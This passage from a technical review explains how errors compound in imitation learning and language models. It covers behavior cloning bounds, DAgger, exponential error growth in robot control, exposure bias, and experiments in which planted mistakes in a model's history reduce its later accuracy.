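The sum reaches the full T²e only if the mistakes come at the very beginning. If they are spread evenly, it is eT(T + 1)/2, about half as much, which matches the early growth in the two-state model without recovery. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) also attribute the T² factor to a learner that cannot recover from a mistake.

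An artificial example, adapted from the lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), shows that the quadratic growth can occur. At each step, a learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. If the picture shows 0, the correct button is the same as in the previous step, and if it shows 1, the correct button changes. The learner can't see which button was correct last time, only which one it pressed. In the demonstrations, the expert always presses the correct button, so the learner reasonably adopts the rule "on 0 repeat my last press, on 1 switch". Once it slips, the rule leads to the wrong button at every step until a second slip cancels the first.

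If the learner slips with probability e per step, the expected number of wrong presses is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)] / (4e) + 1/2

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) credits this formula to Kääriäinen (2006). The two-state model gives the same formula when the recovery rate equals e, because only another slip can bring the learner back. At e = 0.1%, the learner makes 4.7 wrong presses in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If the cases were independent, it would make 0.1 and 0.2.

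The example assumes that the learner slips, but cloning might not produce such a learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example Ross and Bagnell originally used, cloning learns a perfect policy from one demonstration. But they also prove that, with S possible states and N demonstrations, every method has some task on which it does worse than the expert by an amount at least of order ST²/N. This holds even if the learner can try the task N times and get the expert's advice along the way. These hard tasks contain states that the learner has never visited, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads. Cloning achieves this worst-case limit, so other methods can do better only on easier tasks.

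### Training on the learner's own states

Developers can avoid covariate shift by collecting training data from the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and Bagnell's earliest version of this approach, forward training, uses a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. The developers then run it for one step, ask the expert what to do next, and train the second policy on the answers. Each policy learns from the kinds of states it will meet, including those caused by earlier policies' mistakes, so it can learn how the expert recovers from them. But a task with 10,000 steps would need 10,000 policies.

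DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, needs only one policy at a time. Ross and colleagues first train a policy on demonstrations. They then let it perform the task while the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches. They add these corrections to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the combined dataset, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

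How much this helps depends on what a single mistake costs. Let Q(t, s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the task if the system takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. Let a* be the action the expert would have taken in that state. The task has recoverability constant u if

Q(t, s, a) − Q(t, s, a*) ≤ u

for every step, every action and every state that the learner can reach. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, compare walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker may misstep equally often in both places, but u is small in the field and very large on the ridge.

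Ross and colleagues proved that the learner's extra cost is then at most uTe, where e is the error rate on the *learner's* own states, which held-out demonstrations do not reveal. In the proof, the learner performs the first k steps of the task and the expert performs the rest. As k rises from 0 to T, the learner takes over the whole task one step at a time. At each step it takes over, the learner usually acts as the expert would have, which adds no cost. When it acts differently, the cost rises by at most u. Each step therefore adds at most ue on average, and all T steps add at most uTe.

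The two theorems are easy to confuse because both use the same symbol for the error rate. Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic bound with the error measured on the learner's own states. That version is true, because u can never exceed T, but it obscures where the square comes from. If cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, an error rate of e on the learner's own states gives a cost of exactly Te. The square appears only when someone measures the error rate on the expert's states and uses it to predict the cost on the learner's.

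DAgger guarantees that at least one of its policies has a cost of at most uTe plus a constant, if each round has unlimited data, the loss is strongly convex, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. Here e is the average error of the best single policy on all the states DAgger collected. If no available policy can handle all those states, e stays high and the guarantee is of little use.

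The two buttons are an example of this. An expert who took over after a slip would press the correct button at once, so u is 1. But the learner cannot tell that it has slipped, because its last press looks the same either way. In the states it reaches on its own, it is eventually wrong half the time. The expert's corrections don't help, because the correct button can differ even when the picture and the last press are the same. So a system may be almost unable to recover from its mistakes even in a task with excellent recoverability. To recover, the learner would need more information, such as a memory of all the earlier pictures.

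In the racing game, where the camera image does show that the car is near the edge, DAgger quickly brought failures close to zero per lap with as many human examples as cloning had used, according to *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. It also taught a small aircraft to fly between trees in a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. The aircraft's remaining crashes were much like the button problem. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it because of its narrow field of view, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

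DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert available during training. Human drivers find it hard to give precise steering corrections when the car doesn't respond to them. But some kind of interaction seems important whenever the model cannot copy the expert perfectly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes the advantage of interactive methods to letting the learner see the states it reaches during training and learn to recover from its mistakes.

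### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues ask when developers can do without the expert. They divide tasks into three regimes by whether the model could represent the expert's policy exactly and whether the demonstrations include the states the learner will reach. For the second condition, they use the ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If this ratio never exceeds some finite number C, the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the learner reaches.

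| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit all the learner's states? | Extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a ratio of at most C | At most uCTe or T²e, whichever is smaller | A simulator, which gives order Te |
| Hard | No | No | Up to order T²e | An expert on call, which gives order Te |

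In the easy regime, a learner with unlimited data copies the expert perfectly. It never leaves the states the expert visits, so it doesn't matter that the demonstrations never show how to return to them.

The uTe theorem gives the bound for the middle regime. Suppose a human driver is near the edge of the road in 1 step out of 1,000 and the learner in 1 out of 50. The learner visits the edge 20 times as often, so errors there count 20 times as much when it drives as they do in the recordings. If no other state has a higher ratio, the error rate on the learner's states is at most 20e. With e = 0.1%, u = 2 and 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 40, whereas the T²e bound allows the maximum of 1,000. Cloning errors compound much less here because the expert sometimes strayed and then showed how to get back.

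To reduce the burden further, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE, which uses a simulator to find out which states the learner reaches and corrects the training for the difference between those states and the ones in the training data. But retraining changes the policy, which in turn changes the states it reaches. ALICE therefore either trains the policy for each step in turn or repeats the correction until the policy and the states stop changing.

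Other methods also let the learner practise instead of asking the expert for more help. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, train several policies on the same demonstrations and penalise the learner where those policies strongly disagree. The policies tend to disagree in states unlike those in the demonstrations, so a learner that practises avoiding disagreement also learns to stay in familiar states. They prove that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T, with a factor that is small on certain problems where cloning fails. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner that knows exactly where every action leads can reduce the worst-case gap from order ST²/N to order ST^1.5/N without asking the expert anything more.

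It is uncertain how many real tasks fall into each regime, though Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle one is common. They also found that the standard benchmarks of the time fell in the easy regime, and that plain cloning performed excellently on them once the model was flexible enough. Earlier studies had used such benchmarks to demonstrate compounding, so some of the evidence for it probably came from needlessly restricted models. But good benchmark scores don't show that compounding is no problem on the road.

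### Long tasks without a penalty for length

More surprisingly, cloning may not get any worse as tasks get longer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit this finding to a 2024 paper by Foster and colleagues. It applies to learners trained with the log-loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the expert's action. The log-loss summed over a demonstration measures how little probability the model gives to the whole sequence of actions, so a model with a low total is likely to reproduce entire runs.

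A simple case shows why the length of a run may not matter. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state. The developers record 1,000 demonstrations and choose any candidate that matches all of them from start to finish. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in 1.84% of runs has a probability of 0.9816^1000, or about one in 100 million, of matching every demonstration. The chance that any of the million candidates is that bad and still passes is therefore at most 1%. The developers can be 99% confident that their policy reproduces the expert's entire run at least 98% of the time, however many steps a run has.

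If each run either succeeds or fails, the system's probability of failure exceeds the expert's by at most δ, even if every departure from the expert ruins the run. The same argument gives the other growth rates, depending on two conditions.

| What the expert does | How the run is scored | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one rule at every step | Once, for the whole run | Independent of T |
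| Follows one rule at every step | At every step | Order T |
| May follow a different rule at each step | Once, for the whole run | Order T |
| May follow a different rule at each step | At every step | Order T² |

The limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for worst-case tasks includes a factor of T² for two reasons. Every step is scored, so the possible loss in a run grows in proportion to T. Each step can also have its own rule, so a longer task has more rules to learn, but each demonstration still shows each rule only once.

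This doesn't contradict the T²e bound, which takes the error rate as given. When one rule covers every step, a demonstration that is twice as long provides twice as many examples of the rule, and the chance of a first mistake per step falls accordingly. The two-state model doesn't capture this because it keeps *e* the same for runs of every length. But demonstrations of 100 steps support a guarantee only for runs of 100 steps, and a system that continues for 1,000 may reach states that none of the demonstrations contain. The argument also assumes that one of the candidates is exactly the expert's policy, so it applies to the easy regime.

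These results count against the claim that a closed loop is enough to make mistakes compound. The learner's actions determine its later states throughout, and it may be unable to recover from a single mistake, yet its total error need not grow with the length of the task. The results also show that the frequency of first mistakes matters as well as the recovery rate, since a system that rarely makes a first mistake has little need to recover.

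### When small errors grow exponentially

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a joint, and here the theory becomes much more pessimistic. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that seem to be safe from compounding. Their systems are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor over time. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a precise version of the condition. Take two runs with states x and x′ and actions a and a′. For some constant M and some ρ between 0 and 1, the distance between them at step t satisfies

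|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ M × ρ^(t−1) × |x(1) − x′(1)| + M × Σ ρ^(t−1−k) × |a(k) − a′(k)|

where the sum runs over all the earlier steps k. If the runs start together and their actions never differ by more than some amount d, the distance between them can never exceed Md/(1 − ρ), however long they last. Zhang and colleagues call stability the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

But a learner's errors can grow. Suppose a robot arm has strayed slightly from its path, and the deviation would halve at each step if the robot did nothing. The expert kept so close to the path that the demonstrations hardly show how to correct a deviation. The learner happens to respond in the wrong direction, adding 0.7 times the current deviation at each step, so the deviation is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 each time. After 50 steps, a deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre has grown to about 9 millimetres.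 The same fault produces almost no error on the demonstrations, because the deviations there are almost zero.

Doing nothing would be better in this example, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks where even a careful learner would not find that out. The learner's data fit two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. Doing nothing is safe in both, but it is a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that copies the demonstrations accurately therefore destabilises one of the two systems, and it cannot tell which one it is in. They prove that the learner's error in use then exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that either has no randomness or has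 randomness that does not depend on the state.

In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions or no action initially produced larger errors than the cloned policies did. But those errors did not accumulate, and both alternatives eventually outperformed every learned policy. This fits the theory, because the system would have corrected the small errors itself if the learner had not intervened.

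Exponential growth is consistent with the T²e bound, which holds for any task with limited costs per step, because the two results measure errors differently. In the bound, e is the probability of choosing a different action from the expert's. With a continuous range of actions, a learner almost never chooses exactly the same one, so e is close to 1 and T²e is larger than the maximum cost of T. The bound is still true but no longer rules anything out. The horizon-independent result doesn't apply either, because it needs a learner that reproduces the expert's actions exactly in most runs. Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure how far the learner's actions are from the expert's, and this distance can start out tiny and grow at every step. The growth ends once the cost reaches its limit, but by then a robot may have dropped what it was holding.

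The exponential result also depends on conditions that developers can change. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, ordinary cloning avoids the problem, as it largely does in the middle regime that Spencer and colleagues describe. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation. But if the system is unstable and the learner has only the expert's ordinary demonstrations, no method can avoid exponential growth on every task.

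### Acting for several steps without looking

Action chunking, a common technique in robotics, works against this growth in errors. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before it observes its state again. Within a chunk, the robot runs open-loop in the control engineer's sense. The deployment is still closed-loop as defined for AI systems, because each chunk begins from the state where the last one ended.

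In the robot arm example, looking less often makes the learner do better, though an engineer would normally expect the opposite, because each look triggers the learner's wrong response. Suppose the learner uses chunks of four actions and its wrong response affects only the first. The deviation is multiplied by 1.2 in the first step and halved in each of the next three, so it shrinks to 15% of its original size over the chunk. A learner with the same fault that looked at every step would have doubled the deviation over those four steps.

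Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential compounding if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms can meet this condition because the learned policy outputs a desired position, and a fast conventional controller then moves the arm there and corrects small disturbances. The arm and its controller together behave like a stable system. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, combining a diffusion policy with chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error more than using the diffusion policy alone.

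Long chunks are dangerous if the system is unstable without feedback. A person balancing a broom on one hand has to keep watching it, and so does a robot. For such tasks, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert responds to small deviations. They prove that this also prevents errors from compounding exponentially, even though the expert never has to watch or correct the learner.

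Noise injection has been tested on two standard simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a humanoid. On HalfCheetah, enough noise improved cloning about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On the humanoid, noise injection worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse. DAgger's early policies perform badly, so the expert may spend much of the time labelling states that a better policy would never reach.

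Chunking makes the learner respond less often to the results of its own actions, while noise injection leaves the loop unchanged and teaches the learner to recover from deviations. Which method is suitable depends on whether the physical system tends to correct deviations or enlarge them. Without knowing this, an assessor cannot tell whether a robot that acts on its own earlier results would be safer observing its surroundings more or less often.

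## Exposure bias: when a language model reads its own mistakes

Language models are imitation learners too, and their actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on everything it has written so far, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. Even an invoice classifier built on a language model has this loop inside each answer, although nothing passes from one invoice to the next.

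Ordinary training doesn't prepare a language model for its own mistakes. Developers train it to predict each token of human-written text from the tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to human-written text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is a form of behavior cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The T²e bound therefore applies to language models as well.

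Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. During training, it replaces some of the human-written words in the context with the model's own predictions, rarely at first and more often later. The model therefore practises on contexts like those it will create for itself. The method resembles DAgger, but it has no expert to show what should follow a wrong word, so the target remains the next word of the original text. For example, if the original is "the train left at noon" and the model puts "Paris" in place of "at", it learns to continue "the train left Paris" with "noon".

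Many other alternatives to teacher forcing followed, but teacher forcing remained the dominant method. Several studies found that the alternatives produced worse text, which led some researchers to ask whether exposure bias was a serious problem.

### An early dispute about drift

If exposure bias matters, a model should write better after a human opening than after one of its own. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), using models trained on Wikipedia articles. Human openings improved the quality scores of the next 20 words by only about 1%. The gap did not widen as the openings grew from 20 to 60 words, and tests with up to 100 words gave similar results. Human raters also saw a difference of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted the opening.

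The models could even recover from deliberate damage. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of an opening, the continuation was worse at first but improved as the model wrote more. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from building up. In the two-state model, self-recovery would correspond to a high recovery rate.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia in place of the human writers, and measured how much the original model's predictions differed from the copy's, both on real articles and on text the original had generated. Over passages of up to 512 tokens, the total error on the model's own text grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

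Part of the error growth was quadratic, as in the worst case from imitation learning, but the total increase was much smaller. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. The worst-case bound for 512 tokens would have allowed it to be 512 times as high. At this length, the quadratic part of the growth was still smaller than the ordinary part.

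The excess also depended on how the program picked each token from the model's predictions. It was 39% with ordinary random sampling and 25% with extra randomness. The model's error on human text was the same in every case, because the human writer had already picked the tokens. A developer who tested the model only on human text would therefore have missed the difference.

Without randomness, GPT-2 tended to get stuck. In one example, it wrote the same sentence about the breaking of a naval blockade again and again. Such loops are a simple form of amplification. Each repetition of a sentence raises the chance that the model will repeat it again, according to a 2022 study by Xu and colleagues cited in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026).

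Some of the disagreement comes from the conditions, since He and colleagues mostly used random sampling and shorter passages, which favour recovery. But Arora and colleagues found substantial excess error with random sampling too, so the choice of measure probably also matters. Their measure has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas the comparable measures used by He and colleagues are bounded. Both studies also used small, old models and tested whether the text still resembled Wikipedia. A passage with a wrong date can pass that test, but in a calculation one wrong figure can make the result wrong.

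### The argument from exponential decay

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write token by token are doomed in long outputs. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that an answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens but only 0.004% at 1,000. This argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every token and that errors are independent. It also assumes that later tokens cannot correct an error, so a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

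Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, then H steps succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
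|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula, even though it seems to set a limit. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. The last column is less encouraging, because a ledger agent needs 99.99% accuracy per step to finish 100 steps without a mistake in 99 months out of 100.

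Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token matters equally. They divide tokens into key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and others that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With k key tokens, the chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If the other tokens were never wrong and key tokens were wrong 1% of the time, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 40% of the time instead of 0.004%.

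This slows the decay, but it may still be exponential. If key tokens always make up 9% of the text, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct only 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a gentler decline by assuming that long texts need proportionally fewer key tokens, perhaps because even a book depends on a limited number of crucial decisions. That is plausible for some tasks, but they haven't measured it, and a ledger with twice as many payments has twice as many amounts to get right.

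They also point out that a model's accuracy rises when it answers a question several times and takes the most common answer, which they consider incompatible with uniform compounding. But LeCun's formula allows for this, because if 37% of the attempts are correct and the other 63% contain different mistakes, the correct answer will usually be the most common.

In more recent models, accuracy has fallen faster than a constant error rate would predict. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers or replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than exponentially. It stayed high for short tasks, then collapsed around a length that varied by combination from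 7 to 344 steps.

Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their data don't show that mistakes cause further mistakes. They count an answer as correct only if every step is correct, so the chance per step of a first visible mistake must rise as tasks get longer, as it does for the long tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. Mistakes in the reasoning that some models write before answering could still contribute. The researchers say that the mechanism is unresolved.

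*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that a model's accuracy can decline as its context grows, even without an earlier mistake. The model uses attention to pick out the relevant parts of its context, and attention is slightly inaccurate. In this account, the inaccuracies add up as the context grows until they push the model to a wrong token. The paper's formula has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong alternatives. It fitted most results from three thinking models on eight tasks, but failed completely in one case. The constant-error formula fitted poorly.

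### What next-token training can't avoid

As the previous section described, a learner's error over a whole run need not grow with the run's length if the learner can represent the expert exactly and trains with the log-loss. Language models train with this loss, but none can represent the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study learners with this limitation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

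Suppose all documents have 1,000 words, 9,999 out of 10,000 are flawless, and the remaining one is entirely gibberish. A very simple model can't tell the two kinds apart and can only insert gibberish words at a constant rate. Training it to minimise log-loss makes it match the average rate, one word in 10,000. About 9.5% of its documents will then contain gibberish, compared with 0.01% of the human ones. A model that never wrote gibberish would imitate whole documents far better, but its log-loss would be infinite because it would give the one bad document zero probability.

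Rohatgi and colleagues compare the trained model with the best model that the developers could have chosen from the same class:

error of trained model ≤ C × error of best available model + error from limited data

The errors here are distances between distributions of whole texts. For any training objective that adds up a loss for each token, C provably must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text in the worst case. In the example, the best available model differs from human text in about one document in 10,000, and the trained model differs nearly 1,000 times as often.

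They call this error amplification, but in the terms used here, the mistakes in the example only add up, because they don't cause one another. The theorem shows that a small mismatch with human text can have a larger effect on long texts than on short ones. It therefore doesn't show that reading an earlier mistake makes a model worse.

Another statistical method keeps C constant however long the text is, so the effect isn't inherent in the data, but that method takes too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of language models, the researchers prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can do much better than next-token training. With a vocabulary of two tokens, developers can divide C by any fixed number if they use more computation. The theorem doesn't cover training that rewards a model for the result of its whole answer, as reinforcement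 learning does. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues had already proposed reinforcement learning as a way to counter exposure bias in 2015.

### A running sum with a manipulated history

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 17 and "grape" for −5, the correct answers would be 17 and then 12. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

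Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but they didn't keep this up. The best of the first group, Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. According to the length formula, a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the actual accuracy fell from turn to turn.

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A mistake carried over from an earlier turn therefore did not count again, so the decline had to come from new mistakes. The likely causes were the growing length of the context and the growing number of the model's own errors in it.

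To separate the effects of context length and past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. If accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, the errors caused that further decline. They found both effects and named the second self-conditioning.

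Larger models were much more accurate over long tasks. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of language models' useful ability to learn from examples in their context. A history full of wrong sums gives them examples of how to add wrongly, and larger models are better at continuing patterns, including incorrect ones.

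The result is good evidence of amplification because the researchers changed only the history, which rules out a shared cause such as a difficult run. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use, since planted errors may not resemble the model's own. Noorain and colleagues also found some amplification in chains of tool calls, where the models had made the mistakes themselves.

### Thinking, forgetting and checking

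Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may pay less attention to their history, since the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, thinking helps partly by weakening the feedback from earlier answers, and it might not protect the model in tasks where it has to build on its earlier work.

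Developers can also weaken the channel directly by removing older turns from the context. Sinha and colleagues found that Google's Gemma3 12B made fewer mistakes when its context kept only the most recent turns, and the shorter the window, the better it did. The running sum suits this method unusually well because each answer depends only on the last total and the new number. Even here, the window has to include the last total, so a wrong total would persist. A ledger agent whose window left out last week's entries could pay a supplier twice.

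Asking the Gemma3 models to check their earlier answers helped at first, but the checks took up so much of the context that accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from checking, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

The study also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the length formula, these figures imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. They show how much thinking models had improved at long calculations, but not whether GPT-5's earlier errors lead it to make more, because the study didn't manipulate its history.

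Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled what happened in about 20% of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the running sum. The researchers looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task.

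### Which part of a record goes wrong

An average accuracy per turn can hide very different kinds of failure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a model's answers separately on a task similar to the ledger agent's. Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one after another. For each record it wrote a counter, a code and the sum of two numbers, or reported a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in the context throughout.

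The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps of the 20 runs, but the error rate for duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. Both kinds of error become more likely as a record grows, whether or not it contains mistakes. Among duplicates that repeated a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so worse performance on the same task explains little of the increase.

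Serval then changed the counter in one of the model's own answers to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from there and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. The recovery rate for this kind of mistake was close to zero, but the mistake did not grow, because the model continued to add 1 each time.

In a second set of runs, a short reminder of the last correct count came before every message. All 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps, most of them after one. With the same model, task and loop, this outside information raised the recovery rate from almost 0 to almost 1. However, the reminder came from an experimenter who knew the answer, and a real deployment would need an independent source such as a bank statement. Serval also repeated the reminder each time, so the experiment doesn't show that a single correction would have been enough.

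Adding information can cause errors, even when the information is relevant. When irrelevant text came before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, though the sums were hardly affected. A relevant list of the codes seen so far reduced the errors on duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run. An assessor who checked only the duplicates could have concluded that the list made the system safer.

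### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In these experiments the instructions were complete from the start, but people talking to a chatbot often reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the user gave all the information for the same tasks at once.

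The best results for a given task fell only slightly, but the gap between the best and worst results grew much larger. The models could therefore still do the tasks, but whether they succeeded depended heavily on how the conversation went. They often guessed at missing details, attempted a complete answer too early and then relied on it too much. The researchers conclude that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

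This looks like a closed loop with a low recovery rate, although the comparison doesn't isolate the loop. A gradual conversation includes the model's own early answers, but it is also longer than a single instruction and spreads the relevant facts over several messages. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a more direct test by Huang and colleagues, who found that developers can sometimes remove all of a model's earlier replies without making the conversation worse. This suggests a simple remedy for conversations in which the model doesn't need its earlier work.

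Even a harmless earlier answer influences a later one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of related questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby, fixing the first answer as yes or no and measuring how the second shifted. The two versions of each conversation differed by only one token, so that token must have caused the shift. In every model, most of the effect depended on a single pattern in its internal activity, and removing the pattern left at most 17% of the shift. The effect isn't necessarily a fault, since related answers ought to agree, but it becomes harmful when the first answer is wrong.

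### Evidence from more recent models

Much of the strongest evidence on self-conditioning comes from open-weight models with thinking turned off, but developers now mostly deploy models that think. *Pigeonholing* by Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) includes three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation as if the model had given them earlier, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on problems about geometric shapes, and by 36% on programming problems after five planted failures.

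The decline affected all three models on the geometric problems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could think for up to 2,048 tokens, so thinking does not protect a model in every situation. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, because the planted mistakes were different. In the running sum, the earlier errors were in other additions, while in the geometric problems they were answers to the same question the model had to solve. A model may also take the repeated question as a sign that it should answer consistently.

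Further tests on small open-weight models suggest that much of this effect comes from models sticking with a particular answer. The researchers planted randomly chosen wrong options in multiple-choice questions. After ten repetitions, more than 75% of each model's wrong answers were the planted option, compared with the 33% expected if it had picked among the three wrong options at random. Accuracy also fell further with repetition, by between 10% and 42% after one planted mistake and by between 24% and 62% after five. A model's ability to solve a question on its own was a poor predictor of how well it would resist the planted answer.

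Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models on conversations with planted errors. When tested with planted errors, these models scored 43% higher on average than models trained the same way on conversations without them. But the improvement did not necessarily carry over to repeated attempts at a problem in which the models made real mistakes, since a model that has learned to ignore a wrong answer may still be unable to find the right one.

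Results on long conversations suggest the same about GPT-5. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested ten models on instructions that kept changing. GPT-5 did best, averaging 14 fully successful turns, but its recovery score was only 29%, and no other model scored higher. This test didn't manipulate the conversation history either, so its results don't show whether old errors caused new ones or the instructions had become too difficult.

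Commercial models still showed a strong effect of planted answers in 2026, but there is much less evidence that thinking models self-condition across different steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most recent commercial model in these experiments, so the question remains open for the stronger models that followed it. An assessor could test for self-conditioning in a particular deployment by correcting the mistakes in the history of a recorded run and comparing how the model continues from the original and corrected versions.

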